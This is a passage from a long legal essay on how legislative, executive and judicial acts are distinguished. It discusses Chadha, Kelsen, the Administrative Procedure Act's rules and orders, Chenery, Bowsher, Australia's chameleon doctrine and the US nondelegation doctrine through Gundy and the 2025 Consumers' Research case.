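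Powell agreed that the veto was invalid but called it judicial. The House had not enacted a general rule. It had found that six people did not meet existing criteria, a kind of decision that legislatures usually leave to others. He compared this to the House finding a man guilty after a court had acquitted him. Burger replied that federal courts could not have heard an appeal against Chadha's suspension, so the House had not taken over any of their work. Powell thought this was irrelevant, because the House had still done the job of an impartial tribunal, which it would not normally do, and had given Chadha neither a hearing nor a lawyer.

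Chadha won on either view, but the choice of label mattered a great deal to Congress. It had put similar vetoes into nearly 200 statutes, on subjects from arms sales to the budget, and many of them applied to general regulations or broad policies rather than to named people. Burger's reasoning apparently invalidated them all, while Powell's would have left the validity of most undecided. As Merrill notes, the justices described a single activity, deciding whether to suspend a deportation, as legislative, executive and adjudicatory, and commentators "had a field day" with the majority's reasoning.

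### Kelsen's hierarchy of norms

The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen had a general explanation for such disagreements. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he described a legal system as a hierarchy of norms. A norm is anything that lays down what someone ought to do or may do, and it is valid because somebody created it in the way that a higher norm authorised. Officials at every level therefore apply a higher norm and, in doing so, create a lower one.

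In Kelsen's account, almost every legal act both applies a higher norm and creates a lower one. The factory inspector's fine is an example. A constitution authorises a legislature to regulate industry, and the legislature applies the constitution when it passes a statute requiring safe machines. The inspector applies the statute when she writes a standard about guards, and applies the standard when she orders one owner to pay a fine of 200 pounds. That order is also a norm, although it binds only one person. A bailiff then applies the order by taking the money. Kelsen allowed exceptions only at the two ends of this chain. The bailiff's physical act creates no further norm, and at the top is what Kelsen called the basic norm, which lawyers have to presuppose because no higher norm authorises it. He concluded that the state has two basic functions rather than three, creating law and applying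 it, and that no boundary line can separate even those two.

A natural objection is that a court creates nothing when it fines an owner who had no guard on his machine, since he seems to have owed the fine already. Holmes's picture of judging in *Prentis* depends on this view. Kelsen replied that the law attaches penalties to facts as a competent authority has established them, not to the bare facts. An owner who did have a guard, but lost his case and didn't appeal, must still pay, so the judgment has added something to the law. In most cases it must also fix details that the statute left open, such as the amount of the fine.

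If Kelsen is right, nearly every official act makes law, so it is no use asking whether an act does, but one can still ask how much law it makes. A statute may let a judge choose between a fine and ten years in prison, or it may set a fixed penalty. Constitutions usually leave legislatures far more room than either statute leaves the judge. But a legislature that must pass a law to carry out a detailed treaty may have less freedom than an agency that has to regulate in the public interest. Legislating and judging then differ in degree, and the difference does not always match the names of the institutions.

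### The reply from clear cases

A difference of degree can still be a real difference. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, remarked that nobody can draw a line between day and night, but that people can tell light from darkness well enough. Likewise, the existence of railway commissions does not stop anyone from seeing that a statute on speed limits is a rule and that a conviction for speeding applies it. Kelsen's argument does not contradict this, because he denied that a boundary exists but did not deny that acts differ in how much discretion they leave to the person performing them.

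The comparison with twilight, however, assumes a single scale. An hour at dusk may be hard to classify as day or night, but everybody agrees that it is darker than noon. An act of government, by contrast, can be near the legislative end on one test and near the judicial end on another. The table applies the four tests to some of the acts discussed so far, with the two clear cases at the top and bottom.

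| Act | Whom it covers | What it looks to | Makes or applies a standard | Alters rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute setting a speed limit | All drivers | Future | Makes | Yes |
| 40 per cent rise in valuations | All owners in one city | Present undervaluation | Some of each | Yes |
| Fares for named railways | A few companies | Future | Mostly makes | Yes |
| Private act letting someone stay | One person | Future | Makes | Yes |
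| House veto in *Chadha* | Six people | Past facts, future status | Disputed | Disputed |
| Paving charge | Individual owners | Present facts | Mostly applies | Yes |
| Conviction for speeding | One driver | Past | Applies | Yes |

The first three tests give the same result for the top and bottom rows, so those cases are clear. They give different results for several rows in between, and more careful measurement would not help. Classifying the private act requires deciding whether applying to one person matters more than changing the law for the future, and that depends on what the classification is for. The last column barely distinguishes the acts.

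The reply supports a modest use of the distinction. American lawyers who favour a flexible separation of powers often hold what Merrill calls a "core functions" theory, under which Congress cannot give a branch's central work to anyone else, but courts leave doubtful cases to Congress. The US Constitution already protects part of this core by forbidding bills of attainder, statutes by which a legislature punishes people without a trial. A judge can enforce that ban without a general theory of functions. Merrill is sceptical that the wider theory restrains anyone. He argues that the benefits of a new arrangement are concrete and immediate while the harm to a "core" seems abstract and remote, so judges nearly always allow it. He sets out an alternative that would leave Congress to define and divide functions, but in practice he would still have courts step in when a core function was threatened,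 in case Congress ever tried to cripple the executive or the judiciary.

Powell suggested a way to decide the middle cases without a definition. He wrote that reasonable people may disagree about the character of an act, and that it is more helpful to ask whether the act raises the dangers that separation of powers was meant to prevent. In Chadha's case, the danger was that a majority could take away one man's right to stay in the country without following any rule or listening to him. The Denver cases also fit this approach. The Court only had to decide who should get a hearing, so it could look for a dispute about facts specific to the person affected, which is what makes a hearing worthwhile.

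Each feature of an act can then have its own consequence. The state with one railway would let the company contest the figures because they concern its own property. It would publish the fare in advance because passengers and the company have to plan around it. It would let a separate court decide whether the fare is confiscatory because the commission should not judge the legality of its own order. The state could do all this even while its lawyers disagreed about whether the commission had legislated. But someone has to identify the right dangers beforehand, and people who want separation for different reasons will list different ones.

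## Sorting acts by procedure or by who performs them

Officials and judges must classify acts without a theory of which features matter most, so lawyers have fallen back on facts that are easier to establish. They may look at the procedure, in which case the factory inspector is making a rule if she publishes a draft standard and invites comments, and deciding a case if she summons an owner to a hearing. Or they may look only at the institution she works for, in which case everything she does is executive because inspectors belong to the executive.

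### Rules and orders in the Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how US federal agencies make decisions, sets separate procedures for rules and orders. Before making a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and explain the final text. Before issuing an order, it has to hold something close to a trial if another statute requires a hearing on the record.

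The Act's definitions, available on govinfo, begin with a test of content. A rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that is meant to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. The definition also lists specific things that count as rules, including the approval of future rates, wages, prices and corporate reorganisations. The Act defines an order mostly by exclusion, as a final disposition in any matter "other than rule making but including licensing". Adjudication is the process of formulating an order.

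Suppose a commission decides what one gas pipeline company may charge from next January. The decision is a rule, because a rule can apply to a single company and the statutory definition includes setting future rates. It cannot also be an order, since orders come only from matters other than rule making. If the commission makes the same company repay customers for last year's overcharges, that is an order. A permit to extend the pipe into the next county is also an order. The permit governs future conduct, as the price does, but Congress included licensing in the definition of an order.

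Congress later had to work around its own definition of "rule" in a statute that protects small businesses from burdensome regulation. That statute's separate definition excludes "a rule of particular applicability relating to rates", according to OpenJurist's *5 USC 601*. The exclusion would be pointless unless a price for one company otherwise counted as a rule.

These definitions deal quite well with the state that has only one railway. The railway's fare would be a rule, but the company could still get a hearing, because the Act requires trial-like procedures for a rule when the statute on rates calls for a decision on the record. The definitions do not settle what an agency is doing when it announces a new principle while deciding a case.

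### Making policy by deciding cases

The leading case on that question began before the Act. The Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganise. While its plans were pending, its managers bought preferred shares in the company on the open market. Nobody accused them of fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases. But the SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders, and said they should get back only what they had paid, with interest.

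The managers won the first case because the commission had claimed to apply principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust, and the Supreme Court found no such principle in the case law. Justice Felix Frankfurter (1943), in *Securities and Exchange Com. vs. Chenery Corp. et al*, insisted that the grounds of an agency's decision be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained". The commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time justifying it by its own experience and the purposes of the statute.

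In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the commission's second decision. It held that the commission could act even if it had not foreseen the problem and made a general rule beforehand. The choice between making a general rule and deciding a single case lay primarily in the agency's "informed discretion", and a decision could be valid even if it had a retroactive effect. The majority preferred that agencies use rules where possible, but thought that some problems were too unexpected, or varied too much from case to case, for a rule to cover. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that the Court was deferring to the commission's long experience with a problem the commission had never met before. Laboratorium's blog post *I Give Up* (2003) reproduces part of his dissent.

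Jackson had a point, because the managers got the drawbacks of both procedures. No published rule had warned them, as one would have if the commission had legislated first. They did get a hearing, but the commission judged them by a standard it settled on after they had bought the shares.

The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees relations between employers and unions, took the same freedom further. In 1966, while deciding a dispute involving two employers, it announced that companies must give unions the names and addresses of employees before a workplace election. It excused both employers and applied the requirement only to later elections elsewhere. The requirement was a rule by almost any test of content. When another company refused to hand over its list, the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *National Labor Relations Board v. Wyman Gordon Co* (1969). Six of the nine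 justices thought the Board had made a rule without following the procedure for rules. Four of those six enforced the requirement anyway, because the Board had since ordered the company to comply in a case involving that company. Justice Hugo Black and two others saw nothing wrong with how the Board had made the requirement. They considered the Board's two powers "almost inseparably related", according to the Court's syllabus, and would have let the Board choose between them whenever a matter could fit either definition.

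Powell, in *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co* (1974), confirmed that agencies have wide discretion to choose between making rules and deciding case by case. The Board had allowed a union to seek to represent buyers in an aircraft company's purchasing department. Its earlier decisions had treated buyers as managers, whom unions could not represent, and a lower court held that the Board could abandon that position only by making a rule. Powell disagreed with the Board about the statute, reading it to exclude all managers. But he held that the Board could decide case by case whether particular buyers were managers, since their duties differ from one company to another. He left room for courts to intervene if an agency abused its discretion, and noted that nobody in this case faced fines or damages for relying on the old decisions.

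Agencies have good reasons to want this freedom. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, explains that a rule tells all competitors at once what is allowed, while adjudication lets an agency deal with problems it did not foresee. The Labor Board's reliance on cases is harder to explain by these reasons. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, observed that the Board had held both powers for more than half a century and had kept making policy through cases while other major agencies turned to rules.

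After these decisions, a lawyer can usually tell whether an agency is making a rule or adjudicating by checking which kind of proceeding it opened. *Wyman-Gordon* is the main reason not to rely on that check completely, because six justices did not treat the Board's choice of proceeding as decisive, though the company still had to hand over its list.

### The chameleon in *Bowsher v. Synar*

Procedure is less helpful for deciding which branch of government may hold a power. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) arose from a statute meant to eliminate the federal deficit by 1991. Each year two budget offices, one serving the President and the other Congress, would estimate the deficit and calculate the cuts needed in each programme. The Comptroller General, who audits government spending, would review their work and report his own figures, and the President had to order exactly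 the cuts he specified. Presidents appoint the Comptroller General, but only Congress could initiate his removal.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for five justices, held the arrangement invalid. The Comptroller General had to interpret the statute and make judgments about facts to apply it, and Burger considered this the essence of executing a law. Congress therefore could not give the job to someone it had the power to remove.

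Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the label "executive" explained nothing. His best evidence was a fallback in the same statute. If a court struck out the Comptroller General's part, a joint committee would put the two offices' figures into a resolution, both houses would vote on it, and the President would sign it. The resolution would have the same legal effect as the Comptroller General's report, yet nobody would call it executive. Stevens concluded that a function, "like a chameleon, will often take on the aspect of the office" that holds it. In his view, the label for a single decision in *Chadha* had also varied with the office that made it.

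The comparison alone could not decide the case, because if a function's type depends on who performs it, giving it to the Comptroller General should be harmless. Stevens therefore turned to procedure. He classed the Comptroller General as an agent of Congress because of the many duties that earlier statutes had given him. When Congress makes policy that binds the nation, it must act through both houses and present the result to the President. It may delegate such decisions to an independent agency, but not to one of its own committees or officers, because it could then legislate without following that procedure.

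Stevens's argument is more persuasive than Burger's, but it depends on a test of content that he did not spell out. Agents of Congress do many things that affect outsiders. The Capitol Police arrest people, for instance, and Stevens did not object to that. He also did not condemn the Comptroller General's other duties, which included imposing some civil penalties, and he allowed that they might not amount to binding national policy. He therefore had to judge how much policy an act contains, which is close to the question of degree that Kelsen left open. He was confident about the budget cuts because they called for economic forecasts, and he denied that the Comptroller General was a mere clerk in a "green eyeshade".

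### Australia's chameleon doctrine

Australian judges have used the same image since at least 1977, and it is an established doctrine in their courts. They need it because the Australian constitution, as the High Court reads it, allows only courts to exercise the federal government's judicial power and forbids those courts to do most other work. Only judicial power is separated this strictly. Edelman (2016), in *Judicial Power and Chapter III of the Commonwealth Constitution*, quotes an earlier judgment under which Parliament may give executive officers legislative discretion.

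The modern statement of the doctrine comes from a dispute over share purchases. Panel members Jooste and O'Donohue (1991) record in *Titan Hills Australia Ltd* that in July 1991 Australia's companies regulator asked the Corporations and Securities Panel to declare certain acquisitions unacceptable, including purchases of shares in Titan Hills Australia and Precision Data Holdings. The panel could make such a declaration, and follow it with orders, even if a purchase had broken no law. Precision Data argued that these powers were judicial and that only a court could exercise them.

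The High Court of Australia's *Precision Data Holdings Ltd v Wills* (1991) rejected the argument. The judges accepted that courts ordinarily find facts, make value judgments and even form opinions about people's legal rights, but noted that administrators and legislators do these things too. The fact that the panel's orders created new rights was not decisive either, because courts also create rights, as in a child support order, and the same kind of determination may be judicial in a court and administrative elsewhere. The panel's power was administrative because its members had to weigh the public interest and commercial policy, and because anyone who wanted to enforce their orders had to go to a court. When a company later challenged the Takeovers Panel, a successor body, one opinion in the High Court's *Attorney-General (Cth) v Alinta Ltd* (2008) relied on much the same two reasons.

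Parliament can give the same power to both kinds of body. Australian company law lets both the courts and the regulator disqualify people from managing companies. In the High Court of Australia's *Visnic v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2007), a disqualified director challenged the regulator's power to do this. In a case decided the same day, two liquidators, the accountants who wind up failed companies, challenged a disciplinary board that had suspended one of them for three months and the other for nine. All three lost, according to the court's summary, *Vanda Russell Gould v Donald Magarey, David Olifant and Patrick Ponting* (2007).

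In the liquidators' case, *Albarran v Members of the Companies Auditors and Liquidators Disciplinary Board* (2007), Justice Michael Kirby of the High Court of Australia reported critics' fear that the chameleon doctrine lets Parliament decide where the constitutional line falls. If a power becomes administrative whenever Parliament gives it to administrators, giving it to them could never be unlawful. Kirby replied that the courts still examine each statute and that some work stays with judges whatever Parliament writes. The standard example is a murder trial. The doctrine therefore covers only a middle group of powers, and Kirby admitted that it is easier to list what federal courts may not do than what only they may do.

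The other six judges mostly avoided the doctrine. They noted the line of cases on it but saw no need to review them, and decided the appeal on what the board did. The board's members, some from the accounting profession, asked whether a liquidator had done the job adequately and was fit to keep a position of trust. They did not find anyone guilty of an offence. This is again a test of content, and it is not easy to apply, because a nine-month suspension can hurt as much as a fine. Kirby quoted an earlier judgment that called the distinction between punishing and protecting "elusive".

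### Formalists, functionalists and a footnote

American lawyers usually sort approaches to such cases into two schools. A *formalist* decides which of the three powers named in the Constitution an act belongs to, then checks that the right branch performs it. A *functionalist* asks whether an arrangement lets one branch dominate another or keeps the other from doing its main work, and cares little about how the act is classified.

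The Justice Department took the formalist position in a brief against the independent counsel law, which had created a prosecutor outside the President's ordinary control to investigate senior officials. It argued that the Constitution divides federal power into three defined categories, assigns each to a branch, and allows no office outside that scheme. In a separate opinion, the department's Office of Legal Counsel said the division is more than a set of "housekeeping rules" about which branch presumptively does what.

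Formalists have some trouble defining the powers. The speaker in the Federalist Society's *How Did the Framers View Judicial Power* thinks of the three powers as boxes. He searched founding-era sources for a crisp account of what belongs in the judicial box and reports that there isn't one. He adds that until a few decades before the Constitution, people did not think of judging as a separate box, which is consistent with its absence from Locke's list.

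Peter Strauss, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, made the main functionalist case in *The Place of Agencies in Government* (1984). He observed that the Constitution has many provisions on Congress, the President and the Supreme Court but almost none on the departments and agencies beneath them. Since agencies write rules, prosecute and judge, he thought it hopeless to assign each one to a single branch. He would keep the three institutions at the top distinct, and require only that each have enough control over every agency that none can use it alone. For a typical agency, Congress would pass its statute and fund it, the President would appoint its leaders and supervise it to some degree, and the courts would review its decisions. Strauss treated fairness to the person in a particular hearing as a separate matter, which he would protect by dividing work within the agency.

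The Court has not kept to either school. On the day it decided *Bowsher*, it also decided *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor*. There it upheld an agency's power to hear ordinary debt claims between brokers and customers, after weighing how much that power threatened the courts in practice. Four justices joined both majorities. Strauss criticized the inconsistency a year later in *Formal and Functional Approaches to Separation-of-Powers Questions*. Justice White, dissenting in *Bowsher*, called the majority's view "distressingly formalistic" because nobody had shown that the Comptroller General actually took orders from Congress.

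Strauss avoids the problem of labeling agencies, but his approach requires some way to measure when a branch has too much influence. Magill's objection that nobody can measure the balance of power therefore applies to Strauss too.

A formalist can also avoid the problem by classifying an act according to who performs it. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), two Texan cities objected to deadlines that the Federal Communications Commission had set for local decisions on mobile phone masts. The deadlines applied across the country, but the commission had issued them in a declaratory ruling, which is formally a kind of adjudication. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, warned that agencies now hold legislative, executive and judicial power together. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in the fourth footnote of the majority opinion that agencies make rules, such as those for grazing cattle on public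 land, and decide cases, such as whether to revoke a rancher's permit. He conceded that these acts take legislative and judicial forms, but held that they are, and under the Constitution must be, exercises of executive power.

Scalia's "must" is an inference. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so an agency that really legislated would be acting unlawfully. Scalia thought that agencies had been doing this work lawfully since the republic began, so the work had to be executive. The classification also affects who controls an agency, the issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*, but it does not rest on a close look at any particular act. Scalia had once taken such a look, as one of the three judges who heard the *Bowsher* case in the lower court. That court called the budget cuts executive because they required judgments about facts and the interpretation of a statute.

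### What a designer can do with these labels

Both fallbacks give people predictable answers, which matter a great deal to those who run a government. An employer that receives a notice of proposed rulemaking knows that it may send comments, and one that receives a summons knows to hire a lawyer. An Australian minister who sets up a panel of business experts can be fairly sure that the courts will let it operate, as long as it doesn't convict anyone.

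These answers, however, are available only once the work has been assigned, so they can't help someone who is still deciding how to divide it. A member of Congress in 1985 might have asked whether the Comptroller General or Congress itself should settle the budget cuts. A lawyer relying on the chameleon comparison could only have replied that the job would be executive if the Comptroller General did it and legislative if Congress did. Stevens could say which choice was lawful because he had a further reason, independent of the label, which was the danger that Congress would escape its own procedure.

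Classifying a power by who holds it also makes any arrangement look properly separated. Under Scalia's footnote, the factory inspector exercises executive power throughout, from writing the standard to collecting the fine. By that test, no function is in the wrong branch, even though she combines the same tasks that people objected to combining. Scalia could fairly reply that his footnote concerned the branches of the federal government and that he never offered it as a guide to the inside of an agency, but a designer then has to look elsewhere for guidance about the inspector.

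If acts are classified by procedure, a restriction on an official's powers may be easy to evade. Suppose the legislature worries about her influence, so it gives the writing of standards to a separate board and leaves her to decide cases. She then fines an owner for running a cutting machine without an emergency stop button, though no standard mentions one, and explains that a safe machine must have one. Every other owner in the district buys a button that week. Under a procedural test she has only adjudicated, because she opened only a case, but in practice she has set a rule. To prevent this, the legislature would have to forbid her to fine anyone except for breach of a published standard, and that restriction depends on the content of her decision.

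### Procedure as the protection

Someone who favours sorting by procedure can answer that all this is too much to expect of a label. The workshop owner needs warning, a chance to reply, reasons for the decision and somewhere to appeal, and the procedure gives him these without his having to know whether the inspector is legislating. If every procedure has adequate safeguards, it matters much less which one an official uses or what anyone calls it. Stevens's opinion has this structure, since the vote of two houses and the President's signature protect the public whether or not budget cutting is legislative by nature. The Administrative Procedure Act can be defended in the same way, because it lets the public comment on rules and gives the parties to formal cases a hearing, with some separation between the staff who prosecute and those who judge.

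This is the best defence of the procedural approach, and the *Chenery* litigation partly supports it. Because Frankfurter demanded honest reasons, the commission had to hear the managers' case again and stop relying on a legal principle that did not exist. But it then found better reasons for the same decision, and the managers still lost the gain on shares they had bought lawfully.

The larger difficulty is that an agency's choice of procedure also determines who gets a say. Comments protect everyone a policy will affect, while a hearing protects only the party to the case. When the Labor Board decides in one company's case that a certain kind of buyer may join a union, that company can call witnesses, but other employers with similar buyers may learn of the policy only when they read the decision. They can argue against it if their own case comes up, but by then it is precedent and they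 bear the burden of getting it changed.

A designer could take that choice away. The legislature might require an agency to publish for comment any principle it means to apply to people outside the case, and it might bar penalties for conduct that preceded the principle's announcement. The first rule would have covered the Labor Board's announcement of 1966, and the second would probably have saved the water company's managers much of their loss, if a court counted the forced sale as a penalty. Neither rule requires a complete theory of legislative power, but someone other than the agency would have to read its decisions and notice when a ruling about one company's buyers has become a general policy.

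## Separating a rule from its details

The legislature has to decide how much policy an agency may make before anyone can complain that the agency has made too much in its cases. It can hardly allow none, because no statute settles everything in advance. Suppose it wants a factory inspector only to enforce the law. If it required every cutting machine to have a steel guard thirty centimetres high, she would have little to do but measure. If it required machines to be reasonably safe, she would have to work out what safety requires. If it told her to make factories better, she would write the law of factories herself.

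American judges decide how much Congress may leave others to decide under the *nondelegation doctrine*, the rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power. They infer the rule from the opening words of Article I of the Constitution, which give Congress all federal legislative powers.

### Details, contingencies and intelligible principles

Chief Justice Marshall made the first attempt at a test in a case about debt collection. Ballotpedia's *Wayman v. Southard* recounts that Kentucky's legislature had tried to make federal courts in the state follow its own procedure for enforcing judgments, which gave a debtor two more years to pay if the creditor refused certain local banknotes. Marshall held in 1825 that Kentucky could not bind the federal courts, but he thought Congress could let those courts alter the procedure themselves. In a passage reproduced in University of Chicago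 Press' *Article 1, Section 1*, he distinguished "important subjects", which the legislature must regulate entirely by itself, from matters "of less interest", on which it may make a general provision and let others "fill up the details".

The Federalist Society's *John Marshall Defines Non-Delegation Doctrine* calls Marshall's test the first clear attempt to work out what makes a power legislative. The test uses none of the features judges later used to classify acts. Marshall agreed that Congress could have written the rule about filing pleadings, which is general and governs the future, but he let the courts write it because it was of little importance. He conceded that nobody had drawn an exact line between important subjects and details. Importance also depends on who is judging it, since few debtors would have considered a two-year delay a detail.

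*Field v. Clark* (1892) produced a narrower test. The tariff act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee and a few other goods duty-free. It also required the President to suspend free entry for these goods from any country whose duties on American products he thought unequal and unreasonable. Importers objected that he was making law. According to Ballotpedia's *Field v. Clark*, Justice John Marshall Harlan answered that Congress had fixed in advance the duties that would then apply, so the President was a "mere agent" of the lawmakers. In what lawyers call *contingent legislation*, the legislature writes the whole rule, and an official decides only whether the condition for applying it has been met.

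This works well if the condition is something an official can count. A statute might require machine guards in any town where machines injured more than ten workers last year, and an inspector would add up the injuries. If the statute covered factories that were "unreasonably dangerous", the inspector would be choosing where the law applied. The President had that kind of choice in 1890, because he had to decide when a foreign duty was unreasonable.

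The modern test comes from another customs case, *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set a duty of four cents a pound on barium dioxide and let the President raise or lower it by up to half to offset the difference between production costs at home and abroad. Chief Justice William Howard Taft upheld the arrangement. He wrote that Congress may give others discretion if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for them to follow.

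Judges still argue about what Taft meant. In the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that the duty could move only within numerical limits and only after the President had found specific facts. He thinks Taft was summarizing the older tests and that later judges turned his phrase into a much weaker test. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, read the phrase as a general standard that requires Congress to make clear both the policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. Under that standard, Congress must give fuller guidance when the agency can affect the whole economy than when it defines a "country elevator" for storing grain.

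### The invalidations of 1935

Very few statutes have failed the test. *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the *Harvard Law Review*'s commentary on the 2025 case of the same name, counts two decisions that found a failure, both from 1935. Both concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, which Congress had passed in 1933 to lift the country out of the Depression.

In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court struck down a section that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil pumped in excess of state quotas. The subject was narrow and the ban was clear, but Congress had not indicated when the President should impose it. The section therefore resembled the tariff act of 1890 without its condition. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, the only dissenter, thought the President could find enough guidance in the aims of the act as a whole.

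Cardozo joined the others a few months later in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. The act also let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for any trade, usually drafted by a trade association, and made violating them a crime. The government had prosecuted the owners of a Brooklyn poultry business under one of these codes. The Court unanimously held the scheme invalid because it let the President govern every industry in the country with little to guide him except the general aims of rehabilitating, correcting and expanding the economy.

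Nothing since has been as broad as the codes, but Congress has passed many vague statutes and the Court has upheld them. Agencies may license broadcasters in the "public interest" and set "just and reasonable" rates. Kagan defends these decisions by arguing that judges interpret such phrases in light of a statute's purposes and other provisions, which give them content. Justice Scalia offered a different explanation in 1989, writing that once everyone admits that officials must make some policy judgments when they execute a law, the debate is no longer about principle but about degree. A judge who strikes down a statute therefore has to say that Congress left too much open, but cannot say how much would have been acceptable.

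Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring in 2025, suggested that the test may have survived because judges have found no workable alternative, or because they fear that a stricter rule would weaken the President's power to execute the laws. He added that judges now have other ways to restrain agencies. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), they have interpreted agencies' statutes for themselves. Under the *major questions doctrine*, they also expect Congress to speak clearly if it wants an agency to settle a question of great economic or political importance.

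### Whether an agency's rules are legislation

The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to delegate legislative power, but hundreds of agencies write binding rules. Either those rules are not legislation or Congress may delegate some legislative power. The justices disagreed over which in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001).

The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on certain pollutants at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the agency tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles. An appeals court thought the agency had no principle for choosing one limit over another, and invited it to fix the problem by reading its own powers more narrowly. Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, held that "requisite" meant neither more nor less strict than necessary, and that this was enough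 guidance. He also held that an agency could not make an unlawful grant of power lawful by declining to use part of it, because choosing which part to use would itself be an exercise of the forbidden power.

That second point matters to anyone designing an enforcer. If the legislature tells the inspector to make factories better, she might publish a sensible code and promise to keep to it. Workshop owners would then know what to expect, but they would be relying on her restraint, since she could withdraw the code next year. In Scalia's view, a limit satisfies the doctrine only if the legislature sets it.

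Justice Stevens, joined by Justice David Souter, agreed that the statute was valid but thought the Court should admit that the agency was exercising legislative power. He reasoned that everyone would call the pollution limits legislation if Congress had enacted them, so they were also legislation when the agency wrote them. In his view, the delegation was lawful because the statute confined it well enough. He also wrote that a power should generally be classified by its nature, not by who exercises it, which is in tension with his comparison of governmental power to a chameleon in *Bowsher v. Synar*.

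At the other extreme, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002) that a statute giving an agency discretion, however wide, transfers no legislative power. Members of Congress would delegate that power only if they let outsiders do what the Constitution reserves to members, such as voting on bills. In their view, an official who acts within the terms of a statute is executing it, even if the statute gives almost no guidance.

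The legal scholar Gary Lawson replied in *Discretion as Delegation* (2005) that the amount of discretion determines whether an official is executing a law or making one. He has long used the example of a statute that forbids transactions that fail to promote "goodness and niceness" and lets the President specify which transactions those are. By Posner and Vermeule's test, the President would be executing that statute. Lawson thinks nobody who took the words "legislative" and "executive" seriously could agree. His own test is that Congress must make the decisions that are important enough to a statute that Congress must make them. He knows this sounds circular, but argues that it is no more circular than Marshall's test.

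Posner and Vermeule have the clearer rule, but like Scalia's footnote about agencies, it doesn't address how the work should be divided. Under their rule, the inspector told to make factories better would hold no legislative power, and knowing this wouldn't help a workshop owner. Lawson at least identifies what the owner objects to, but he can't say in advance how a court would classify the statute that requires machines to be reasonably safe.

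### Gorsuch's alternative

Gorsuch tried to do better in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). In 2006 Congress required sex offenders to register, and left the Attorney General to specify how the duty applied to the more than half a million people convicted before the act. The government prosecuted one of them, Herman Gundy, for failing to register. Kagan, writing for four justices, read the statute as requiring the Attorney General to register earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left him only questions of timing and logistics. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's approach if a majority were willing.

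Gorsuch, in dissent, read the same words as letting the Attorney General register all of these people, some of them or none, and change his mind later. In place of the modern test he proposed three older ones:

- details: when Congress regulates private conduct, it must make the policy decisions, but others may fill in the details;
- facts: Congress may make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds;
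- shared ground: Congress may give broad discretion over matters that already fall partly within another branch's own powers, such as foreign affairs.

The first two are the tests of *Wayman* and *Field*. The second is more useful because it gives a judge a definite question to answer, whether the official is reporting a fact or choosing a policy. The first has the same difficulty that Marshall faced. Gorsuch would surely let the inspector decide how many bolts hold a guard in place, but not whether factories need safety rules at all. Most of her standards fall between those two. Kagan warned that if the registration law was invalid, most of government was too, because Congress so often leaves officials to work out what is feasible.

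Kagan and Gorsuch applied different tests in *Gundy*, but they also disagreed about what the statute meant. Kagan read it to require registration as soon as feasible, and on that reading it would have had a fair chance under Gorsuch's tests. Gorsuch read it to require nothing, and on that reading it would have been hard to uphold under Kagan's.

### What the first Congresses did

Gorsuch and his allies claim to be restoring a limit that the Constitution's framers took for granted. In *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley argue that no such limit existed. They say eighteenth-century lawyers thought a legislature could authorise others to make rules, so long as it did not give up its power permanently, and regarded carrying out such instructions as executive work. They can point to many early statutes, several of which Kavanaugh lists in his 2025 concurrence.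 From 1789 Congress let the President write the regulations for paying pensions to wounded soldiers. In 1790 it let three senior officials grant patents for inventions they considered sufficiently useful and important, and in 1794 it let the President impose an embargo on shipping whenever he thought public safety required it.

Ilan Wurman answered in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021) that members of the early Congresses did object to delegation on constitutional grounds. His best-known example is the 1791 debate on post roads. A member of the House proposed letting the President choose the routes. Madison and others objected that the Constitution gave that choice to Congress. The House rejected the proposal, and Congress then listed the roads town by town. Mortenson and Bagley read the episode as a dispute over local advantage, since a post road was valuable to a member's district.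 They also note that the same statute let the Postmaster General contract for additional routes.

Gorsuch responds to the early statutes by arguing that pensions, patents and post roads did not involve the traditional legislative work of making rules for private conduct, and that embargoes touched on foreign affairs. Refuting him would require an early statute that gave officials wide discretion over the rights of ordinary people in domestic matters.

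Nicholas Parrillo thinks he has found one in the federal tax on houses, land and slaves that Congress enacted in 1798, which he studies in *A Critical Assessment of the Originalist Case Against Administrative Regulatory Power* (2021). Congress set a total of two million dollars and divided it among the states. What each owner paid within a state depended on how officials valued the property, and Congress gave them no formula. It put the assessors in each state under a board of commissioners, which could raise or lower the valuations of a whole district by whatever proportion appeared "just and equitable". Parrillo found that the boards used this power on a large scale, and found no sign that anyone at the time thought it an unlawful delegation.

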